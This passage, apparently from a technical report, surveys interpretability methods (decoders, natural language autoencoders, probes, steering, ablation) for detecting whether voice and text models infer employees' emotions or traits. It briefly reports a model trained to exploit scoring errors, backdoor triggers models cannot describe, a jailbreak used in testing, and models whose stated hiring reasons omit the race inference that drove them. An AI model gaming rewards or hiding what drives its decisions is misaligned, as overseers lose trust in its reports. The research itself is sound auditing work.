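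Reading every layer is not sufficient either. Choi and colleagues also built a decoder that read the keys and values, the numbers attention uses at each layer. It read about as well as the other decoders but was poor at steering. An edit made in small steps to change a decoder's answer can affect the decoder while hardly affecting the model.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the decoders read the model's internal state. The researchers found 14 neurons that influenced whether the model took a user to be French, and increased their activity without changing the user's words. The model became more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers followed fairly closely, although nobody had trained it on such edits. A decoder that only recovered the user's words would not have changed its answer. The one-layer decoder did as well here as the all-layer one,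 so its failure at steering does not mean it was reading the wrong information.

### Activation oracles and concept decoders

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of tasks, with about a million examples. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words before or after a given activation. They then tested one decoder on versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that every user had one particular gender, and to deny knowing it. These models revealed nothing when asked "What gender do you have on file for me?" The decoder picked the right gender 97% of the time when choosing between "male" and "female".

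This is good evidence that a decoder can detect an assumption even when the model has been trained to deny it. But the task was easier than finding a covert inference in normal use, because each model had been trained to make one fixed assumption about everyone. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often give wrong answers and do not indicate when an answer is uncertain.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder whose answers are easier to check. An encoder sits between the activations and the decoder. For each token, the encoder picks the 16 most active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder sees only those. An auditor can therefore look up which concepts an answer could have come from. The researchers left users' gender and age out of the question-answering training, and on those attributes this decoder eventually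 did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that saw the full activations.

The relevant concepts are not always the ones an auditor would look for. For one male user, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which an auditor searching the list for "male" would have missed.

### Descriptions that need no question

All these decoders need someone to ask a question, so they only partly solve the problem of unlisted attributes. The developer no longer has to train a separate probe for trade union membership, but still has to think to ask about it. A question such as "Is the employee angry?" can also prompt the decoder to guess, giving a plausible answer whatever the activations contain.

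Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs no question. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation at one token and one layer and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, the training minimises the average squared error:

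$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to produce summaries of text snippets from activations. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries used for this training, emphasising what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones from which the reconstructor comes closest to the original activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

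The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

This loss does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code in which, for example, the order of the bullet points carried information. To test this, the researchers shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

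The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested it planned to use "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The new ending then appeared about half the time, sometimes in garbled lines.

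### The English speaker whom the model took for a Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote entirely in English and the model replied in Russian. The user's mention of vodka did not seem to be the cause, because the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

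According to the descriptions, the model had inferred that the user was probably a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions named each language in five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model started writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbaliser had simply tended to mention foreign languages, the others would have appeared too.

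This inference was strong despite such slight cues, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign users' messages in the training data into English but left the matching replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of the writer's native language in English text, because they would help it predict the reply. The researchers then looked for such data and found it. This makes the explanation convincing, although retraining the model without the faulty data would test it more directly.

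This inference about a person's background changed what the model did, although the model never stated it. A developer would have been unlikely to train a probe for it in advance. The call-centre developer could use an autoencoder in the same way, but would have to train one on its own voice model because the studies described here all used text. It could generate descriptions at several points in a few hundred calls and search them for any personal attribute. If "speaker with a Polish accent" kept appearing just before the coaching note, the developer could train a probe for accent and run a paired test.

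### Invented details

Decoders can produce descriptions that contain false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on a passage about Korean historical records, a description got the theme right but stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not name. Across many passages, claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. If a description of a call read "the agent is furious about the customer's third refund request", the developer should treat the anger as something to investigate and disregard the number of requests until it has checked the recording.

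These findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The same rules of thumb may not work for claims about what a model assumes or intends, which are harder to verify.

More training does not necessarily solve the problem. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents extensions to the method that reduce the number of false claims, but also reports that long training could worsen results on some auditing tests. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training reward so that the method models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of aiming at a single one. With this change, invented claims grew more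 slowly during training, and the descriptions stayed as useful as before.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as a test at all. They argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "Polish speaker" whenever an employee sounded tired. The reconstructor could learn that these words go with a tired voice and produce the right numbers, so the false description would score well. The tests with paraphrases and translations would not catch this, because they preserve the description's meaning, including the error. Editing the description and watching the model's behaviour, as in the rabbit example, is a better check, but it takes more work and often fails.

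A decoder can also describe the person correctly but misreport what the model has inferred. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has registered several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An activation oracle might put those facts together itself and report that the model has inferred the user is Irish. An overly powerful probe raises the same problem, but it is more serious here because the decoder is a whole language model. The call-centre developer should therefore give the transcript of the same call to an ordinary language model. If that model also concludes that the employee is angry, the decoder may have drawn the conclusion itself from words preserved in the activations.

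### What a description leaves out

Suppose the developer generates 5,000 descriptions and none mentions an employee's mood. The verbaliser may have left mood out, because it has fewer than 500 tokens for each description and is trained to use them on whatever most improves reconstruction. If mood accounted for 1% of the variance in the voice model's activations (an invented figure), an autoencoder that never mentioned mood could still score as high as 0.99, and real ones score 0.6 to 0.8. A good overall score is therefore little evidence that the descriptions would include a faint attribute.

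The descriptions also depend on which layer the autoencoder is trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned those errors. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that often mentioned the specific habits the model had learned, but not the scoring errors. A developer who used only the later layer would have missed the reason for those habits.

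The computation required makes such gaps more likely. Each token examined takes about 500 tokens to describe, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A developer therefore has to sample from longer transcripts, and might skip the few seconds in which an employee lost her temper.

Question-based decoders can also miss information. Huang and colleagues used a prompt that tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions, then asked their concept decoder what the model was thinking about. The decoder identified the dangerous request more than three times as often when they bypassed the encoder and gave it the full activations. The activations contained the information, but the encoder's 16 concepts did not convey enough of it.

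These methods may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other techniques can detect it in the activations. If the voice model stored an employee's mood in a similar way, a probe might detect the mood even if it never appeared in a verbaliser's descriptions.

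## Testing for emotion and personal traits in voice, images and text

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that read text. But the European Commission interprets the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work as covering emotions inferred from a voice or a face, not from wording, so the developer of the voice model needs evidence about sound. Most of that evidence dates from 2026, and it is fairly consistent. Several voice models retain a lot of information about how someone spoke, but it often has little effect on the models' answers.

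### Speaking style, from the recording to the answer

Most voice models have three parts. An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the answer.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through these parts in four open models. They used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles: happy, sad, confused, laughing, whispering, carefully enunciated and ordinary. Because the words stay the same, a probe cannot identify the style from them. The researchers trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth.

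The probes were right about half the time in the first encoder layer and 82% to 85% of the time in the later layers, while guessing would be right 14% of the time. This was true even of Whisper, which only transcribes speech. The encoders had therefore made speaking style easier for the probes to detect than it was in the first layer, which is better evidence of inference than a high score alone.

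The researchers then asked the three models that include a language model to describe each speaker's tone, and sorted the replies by keyword. They also measured whether the replies depended more on the words or on the style:

$$\text{reliance on words} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)}$$

$\hat t$ is the tone the model named, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the style. NMI is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A result near 1 means the sentence largely determined the answer.

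| Model | Best probe in the encoder | Probe at the last layer | Tone named correctly | Reliance on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 74% | 54% | 0.27 |
| Chroma | 85% | 60% | 23% | 0.84 |

Qwen2-Audio is the clearest case of a model that encodes tone without using it. A probe could still identify the speaking style from the model's last layer, but the model's answers were only slightly better than guesses. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry even when the speaker was laughing or whispering.

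The gap between the probes and the answers is probably smaller than it looks, because the probes learned the seven labels from examples, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni called one sad recording "sleepy", which counts as an error although it reflects the speaker's low energy. The measure of reliance on words is also biased towards words, because there are far more sentences than styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters to correct for this, Qwen2-Audio still scored 0.79, but Chroma fell to 0.32, so it is doubtful that Chroma relies mainly on words.

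### Emotion that a model can use when asked

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, compared encoding and use more carefully. They gave four voice models recordings that matched in wording but differed in emotion, or in whether the speaker was asking a question. They scored the models' answers on the transcript alone, on the recording, and on the transcript with a written note about the tone. They then calculated how much of the note's benefit the recording provided:

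$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript}}$$

The study tested eleven combinations of model and recordings. In eight, the correct category was readable from the late layers of the language model. In seven, the recording still helped less than the written note, and in one of those seven it did not help at all. On the clearest emotion tests, a linear probe could extract 1.49 to 1.75 bits out of a possible 2, so a weak signal does not explain why the recordings helped less there.

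Phi-4-multimodal was an exception. Its encoder barely captured emotion on one set of recordings. On two others, it captured emotion midway through processing but lost much of it before passing its output to the language model. A developer of such a model would have a stronger claim that it does not infer emotion from tone. But the encoder still preserved the difference between questions and statements, so the developer would have to test emotion separately.

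A model's answers to questions about emotion can depend on specific neurons. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) searched three open models for neurons that were unusually active for one emotion. With their two best selection methods, switching off 0.5% of the monitored neurons cut accuracy on the matching emotion by about 12 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy on other emotions changed by 2 points or less on average, and switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

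Both studies asked the models about tone, which may have prompted the inference. The call-centre developer should therefore record activations while the voice model writes its ordinary summaries and notes, using prompts that don't mention emotion.

### Pain that only the voice reveals

Pain is a useful comparison because researchers can safely induce mild pain while a speaker reads unrelated sentences. The European Commission, however, treats pain as a physical state, which the ban on inferring emotions does not cover. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used 4,658 recordings of 51 people, many of whom had a hand in near-freezing water. The speakers read neutral sentences and stated their pain on a scale from 1 to 10.

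Seven voice models distinguished pain from no pain with 89% to 99.7% accuracy when the speakers stated their pain ratings. On neutral sentences, where only the voice could reveal pain, all seven scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. Giving the models 20 labelled examples from the same speaker hardly helped.

Information about pain was nevertheless present in the early layers. A probe on the first encoder block of Qwen2.5-Omni reached 74.1% on speakers who were not in the probe's training data. A classifier using 88 standard measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, reached 65.7%. Pain became harder to detect in deeper layers, whereas speaking style became easier to detect through the encoder. The model seems to have started with a detailed record of the sound, rather than an inference about pain, and gradually lost the part of that record that indicated pain.

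Some of the models could detect the relevant sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the higher-pitched of two clips every time and the louder one 96% of the time, but it could not recognise pain. Li and colleagues gave it pairs of clips in which the same speaker read the same sentence, and asked which clip showed more pain. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 82% when they added written measurements of the sound to the prompt, but the measurements did not help with single recordings.

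OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the clips in which the speaker reported little or no pain, compared with 6% when it had only the transcript. Hearing the voice led it to attribute a health condition to people who did not have it. An accuracy score alone would not show these errors, so the developer should also report how often the model attributes an emotion to calm employees.

### A model without a speech encoder

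Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate speech encoder. It cuts the sound into 40-millisecond slices and passes them almost directly to its language model. A developer using such a model has to audit the language model itself, because it does nearly all the processing.

Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, trained probes on the input to Gemma's first layer and on the output of each of its 48 layers. They used 4,620 short recordings of people reading sentences aloud, and gave the model no written prompt. Information about the speakers was most readable in the early layers, but some of it lasted much longer than the rest:

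| Attribute | Measure | Peak | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which known speaker is talking | Accuracy | 99.7% (layer 6) | 0.4% |
| Pitch | Share of variation explained | 0.93 (layer 4) | 0.24 |
| Loudness | Share of variation explained | 0.94 (layer 5) | 0.03 |

The speaker's gender was almost perfectly readable at layer 8, with a macro F1 of 0.998, and remained strongly readable in deep layers. The paper's text gives the same score for the last layer, but its table indicates a drop of more than 5% somewhere after layer 33. American dialect region was hard to read at every depth, with a best score of 0.25.

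The researchers did not probe for emotion or test whether Gemma uses any of these attributes. Pitch and loudness often change with emotion, so the early layers contain relevant clues, but being able to read pitch with a probe does not show that the model has inferred anger. The gender finding is more directly relevant to the call-centre case. If the developer's model also retains information about gender in its later layers, the developer should test whether male and female employees receive different notes for the same words.

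### Whether tone changes what a system does

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on calls where the right action depends on more than the words. In one scenario, a customer offers a debt collector forty dollars and says it is all they have until Friday. The system should process the payment if the customer sounds calm, but start a financial hardship review if the customer is sobbing.

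A system might choose the right action from the words alone, so Mangla compared each system's score on the recordings, $A$, with its score on exact transcripts, $T$. He then subtracted the same difference for a pipeline in which a language model reads only an automatic transcript:

$$\text{gain from sound} = (A - T)_{\text{system}} - (A - T)_{\text{words only}}$$

Only 11 of the 23 systems that could be given this test had a gain reliably above zero. For the four leading systems, the gain on emotional calls was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the instructions contained a rule linking the caller's state to an action. Without such a rule, the gain was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.11, which does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to an employee.

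The scenarios with a stated rule may differ in other ways from those without one, so Mangla added the missing rule to those without one and retested two models. Each model's rate of choosing the right action rose by 0.17. One model also improved on calm calls, which suggests that clearer instructions accounted for part of the gain.

When the leading systems correctly identified an acute state such as panic or grief, they still took the action suggested by the words only 6% of the time, compared with 52% for less dramatic states such as confusion and resignation. A developer who tested only quiet frustration could therefore miss an effect that appears when an employee panics. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because most of the voices were synthetic, no person had rated most of the clips, and the AI judge that approved them agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips.

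Models may also neglect tone because the text outweighs it. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six voice models recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice, for example by describing a female speaker as male. The models followed the text in 78% of these conflicts. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the representation that the encoder passes to the language model. Even so, the researchers estimated that the text contributed about 18 times as much to the answer as the sound did.

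The researchers then blocked some layers of the same model from drawing on the contradictory text while it wrote its answers. The share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. The model had information about the voice all along, and its answers depended on that information once the text had less influence. This worked only when the model wrote freely, not when it chose from fixed options. A developer should therefore test the actual coaching notes, because a multiple-choice test might miss the effect.

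### Images and developers' own tests

The ban applies to faces as well as voices, but images also reveal personal attributes through objects and surroundings. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested what seven models could infer about the owners of photographs in which the clues did not come from a visible person. The best model was right 77.6% of the time. More capable models did better, so current ones can probably infer more.

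A photograph of someone's living room is not biometric data, so the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation would not cover a model's guess about the owner's religion based on an object on a shelf. The guess could still involve special-category data under the GDPR. Because the ban depends on the source of an inference, the call-centre developer would need controlled recordings if it added webcam video. In these, the same employee would say the same words in front of the same background with different facial expressions. The developer should also run the test without sound, to separate the effect of the face from that of the voice.

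Developers have tested for some of these inferences before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for an early voice model, distinguishes two kinds. "Ungrounded inference" means guessing something the audio alone cannot establish, such as a speaker's intelligence or religion. "Sensitive trait attribution" means naming something the audio could plausibly reveal, such as an accent. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for the first kind and hedge its answers to requests for the second. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

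Like other refusal tests, these cover only what the model expresses when someone asks. The distinction between the two kinds also doesn't match the law, because under the AI Act, inferring race from a voice does not become acceptable when the voice provides good evidence.

### The speaker's emotion and the other person's

Text allows closer study of whose emotion a model represents. To find out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps two speakers' emotions apart, Sofroniew and colleagues independently varied the emotions of a human and an AI assistant in invented dialogues between them.

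The researchers found one set of activation patterns in Claude for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets point in almost unrelated directions. The results were similar when they renamed the characters "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. Claude therefore distinguishes the user's emotion from the assistant's by who is speaking.

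If the voice model works in a similar way, the developer would need one anger probe for the current speaker and another for the other speaker, and would have to know whose turn it is. The developer should also look at the point where the model starts writing about the employee, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the representation of a person's emotion becomes active again when a later sentence refers to that person.

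Even then, an active emotion pattern may not describe anyone's feelings. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller. When the stated dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user still sounded happy. The pattern reflected the danger of the situation. Similarly, a sign of anger during a refund dispute might reflect the dispute rather than the employee's mood.

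The researchers also tried to find a lasting representation of a character's emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or did not mention their feelings. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The call-centre developer should therefore check any emotion probe on real calls, even if it scores well on held-out recordings by the same actors.

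The directions that emotion probes find can also affect what a model writes. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) added directions from probes that distinguished joy from anger to Llama 3 70B's activations while it responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." Three people rated the tone of 80 sentences from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The average rating was 7.29 when the model was steered towards joy and 1.08 when it was steered towards anger.

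However, the anger sentences were mostly incoherent, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. The experiment also didn't include a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the incoherence came from disturbing the model in general. More importantly, Choi and Weber changed the emotion of the model's own writing, whereas the useful experiment for the call-centre case would change the model's estimate of the employee's emotion and measure whether the advice changes.

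Emotion patterns are also fairly similar across languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) compared the average directions for each emotion in three families of open models with those in human-written texts, and found they were about as similar for other languages as for English. A developer that sells to call centres in several countries shouldn't assume that a model infers emotion only in English, though it would still need to test speech in each language.

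### How an unused emotion could start to affect the notes

The call-centre developer might find that a probe can detect employees' moods from the voice model's late layers, but that paired tests show no effect on the notes. That would support the claim that the product does not use staff emotions, but only for the version and instructions tested.

A small change to the instructions could alter the result. A call centre might add "be encouraging if the agent sounded upset", which is the kind of rule that made tone matter in Mangla's tests. Extra data could have a similar effect. Many companies could use ordinary software to measure the pitch and loudness of calls and add the figures to the prompt. In the pain study, such figures helped most when a model compared recordings of the same person, and a call centre has hundreds of recordings of each employee.

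Replacing the underlying model is another risk. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have nearly identical encoders, but tone influenced Qwen2.5-Omni's answers far more. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to its additional training in producing speech, which rewards a model for tracking tone. That explanation is plausible, although the two models also differ in their projectors and language models. A developer that upgrades its product so it can talk to employees might therefore also make it more responsive to their moods.

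Light further training could have the same effect, but the evidence is indirect. Peng and Nuchged found that a single change to a model's activations could push its answers towards an emotion it had been neglecting, which suggests a small adjustment may be enough. But the change pushed answers towards that emotion generally and did not reliably correct the wrong ones. Koduru and colleagues retrained only Qwen2-Audio's projector to favour style over words, and the model's reliance on words stayed at 0.98. Training the language model itself might work better, particularly if team leaders rated the notes and preferred gentler ones after an employee had sounded upset.

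The developer should therefore repeat the paired tests for each new version of the model and after any change to the standard instructions. It also needs to control which instructions and data call centres can add, or one of them could make the model respond to staff emotions without the developer knowing.

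## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

Suppose the call-centre developer has two findings. A probe can read employees' moods from the voice model's activations, and the paired test showed that an angry voice raises the chance of a "stay calm" tip by 2.1 percentage points. These findings leave open whether the model uses the information about mood to produce the tip, because the tip might depend instead on loudness, which the model also encodes. To find out, the developer has to change the activations that encode mood, while changing the others as little as possible, and see whether the notes change.

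### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. The developer first needs a direction that represents anger. It can use the weights of an anger probe, or subtract the average activations on calm recordings from the average on angry ones. While the model writes a note about a calm call, the developer replaces the activations $h$ at some layers with

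$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. If "stay calm" tips become more common, the model's later layers can respond to that direction. This does not show that they respond to it in ordinary use, when nobody is adding anything.

Ablation removes a direction. The product $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures how far the activations extend along the direction, and the developer subtracts exactly that much:

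$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If angry recordings stop getting more tips than calm ones after ablation, the model was relying on the ablated direction or on something closely tied to it. Ablation is therefore a more direct test than steering of whether the model ordinarily uses that direction.

Ablation can also change the model's activations drastically. Suppose that calm recordings average 20 along the anger direction and angry ones 24 (invented numbers). Ablation moves both to 0, a value that may never occur in practice. Setting both to the midpoint, 22, also removes the difference but disturbs the model much less.

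Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, such as a layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but with the saved activations in that component. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. It is also possible to patch a single direction. To patch from input $A$ into input $B$, the researcher computes

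$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A \cdot \hat{v} - h_B \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The call-centre developer would copy activations from the angry version of a script into the run on the calm version. If the model then gave more "stay calm" tips, that would suggest that the copied activations carry whatever makes the angry version different. The size of the change to the activations comes from a real recording, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

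Patching is harder with speech because the angry and calm recordings do not line up slice by slice. The developer could patch only the last token before the note begins, but the model would still be able to use the earlier, unpatched positions through attention.

### Steering what a model assumes about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, steered the user model of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. For each of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the user model towards two contrasting kinds of user and asked GPT-4 which answer went with which user. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, while guessing would be right half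 the time.

Steering also changed the chatbot's factual claims. When asked about transport to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. A user would have had no way of knowing that this answer depended on an assumption about their socioeconomic status.

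Chen and colleagues also found that the best direction for reading an attribute is not necessarily the best for steering the model. One set of probes used activations from a point where the model was about to state the attribute. Another used activations from the last token of the user's message, where the model was about to answer a request. The first set was slightly better at reading all four attributes, but steering with it succeeded for only 80% to 93% of the questions.

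Holmov and colleagues found a much larger gap when they steered Llama 3.1 8B from one belief about the user to another and checked its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. They tested 13 attributes, including the user's apparent emotional state. Directions calculated from ordinary activations changed 21% of the answers, not many more than the 13% that random directions changed. Directions trained to write beliefs into the model changed 78%. A developer who tried only the directions calculated from ordinary activations might have concluded that the model makes little use of what it encodes about users. The trained directions were not very precise, though, since they also changed 37% of the answers about attributes the researchers were not targeting.

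Steering can also correct a wrong assumption. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied what happens when users say who they are and then talk about things that people associate with another group, for example when a man asks about clothing design. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three open models. Each conversation began with an introduction, which sometimes stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and continued with six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

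The stereotypes sometimes outweighed the gender that users had stated. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B assigned some users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, the wrong assumption also affected the answers. When users asked for things like advice or a story about themselves, the share of answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. The models rarely made this mistake when a user asked "What is my gender?"

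The researchers then added the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. By the end of the conversation, the models rated that group as the most likely in over 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Too much steering ruined the answers, until they consisted only of the group's name.

A second attempt largely failed. For users who had not introduced themselves, the researchers steered the model towards a class the probe had learned as "no information". Answers to the indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often, possibly because adding a direction does not remove the cues already in the activations. This matters for the call centre because the developer wants a model with no estimate of an employee's mood, and steering the model towards "calm" for every employee would replace one estimate with another.

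### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The clearest evidence that models use sensitive attributes in a workplace task comes from Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave commercial and open models real CVs, changed the candidates' names to signal race or gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

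With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2% to 11%. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

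To test whether internal representations of race and gender caused the gap, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They calculated a direction for each attribute from a separate set of short invented scenarios and shifted the activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$h' = h - \sum_{d} \left(h \cdot \hat{u}_d - b_d\right)\hat{u}_d$$

Here $d$ is race or gender, $\hat{u}_d$ is its direction and $b_d$ is the midpoint. The researchers made this edit at every token and every layer. They used the midpoint because plain ablation had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

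After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain these small gaps, because scores on a broad knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In the settings without bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

Another experiment shows how an intervention can help identify an inference. The researchers removed the names and listed an alumni group from one of two historically Black universities (Howard and Morehouse) or two mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Intervening on the race direction, which the researchers had calculated without any mention of universities, removed most of this preference. The models had apparently inferred race from the university and used it, rather than responding only to the university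 itself.

With the simple prompts, there was almost no gap for an intervention to explain, but the same models relied on race when the prompts were realistic. The call-centre developer should therefore run its interventions on the product's actual prompts and on whole calls.

A study of film recommendations used random directions as a control. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models conversations with cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang, then asked for five films. They used patching to find the layers where the cues had most effect, and removed a direction there with adjustable strength:

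$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the component along the race direction cut the share of films associated with the user's apparent race by up to 12.8 percentage points, while doing the same with a random direction changed it by 0.1 points. However, the largest cut came at a strength of $\alpha = 5$, which leaves −4 times the original component, whereas $\alpha = 1$ removes it exactly. Using $\alpha = 5$ is closer to steering the model the opposite way than to removing a cue, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses race.

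The edits also varied in precision. Removing the gender direction from Mistral 7B reduced gender-associated films by 16.9 points and barely changed race-associated ones. Removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B reduced age-associated films almost as much as race-associated ones when conversations also contained age cues. A developer who ablates anger should therefore check whether the edit removes anything else from the notes.

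### How much of the call-centre effect runs through anger

To connect its two findings, the developer calculates an anger direction from recordings by actors who do not appear in the 1,000 pairs. It contrasts angry recordings with cheerful ones that are equally loud and fast, to keep volume and pace out of the direction. Then it has the model rewrite the notes for every pair, first with the anger direction removed and then with a random direction removed. All the numbers here are invented.

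| Version of the model | Tip after angry recordings | Tip after calm recordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.2% | 4.1% | 2.1 points |
| Random direction removed | 6.1% | 4.1% | 2.0 points |
| Anger direction removed | 4.6% | 4.2% | 0.4 points |

The share of the effect that runs through the anger direction is the part of the gap that disappears when the developer removes it:

$$\frac{2.1 - 0.4}{2.1} = \frac{1.7}{2.1} \approx 81\%$$

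The same calculation gives about 5% for the random direction, so an arbitrary edit would not cause the same drop. Because the developer matched the recordings for loudness and pace, the result also suggests that the model responds to anger itself, which the paired test did not settle. This strengthens the paired test's evidence against the developer's claim.

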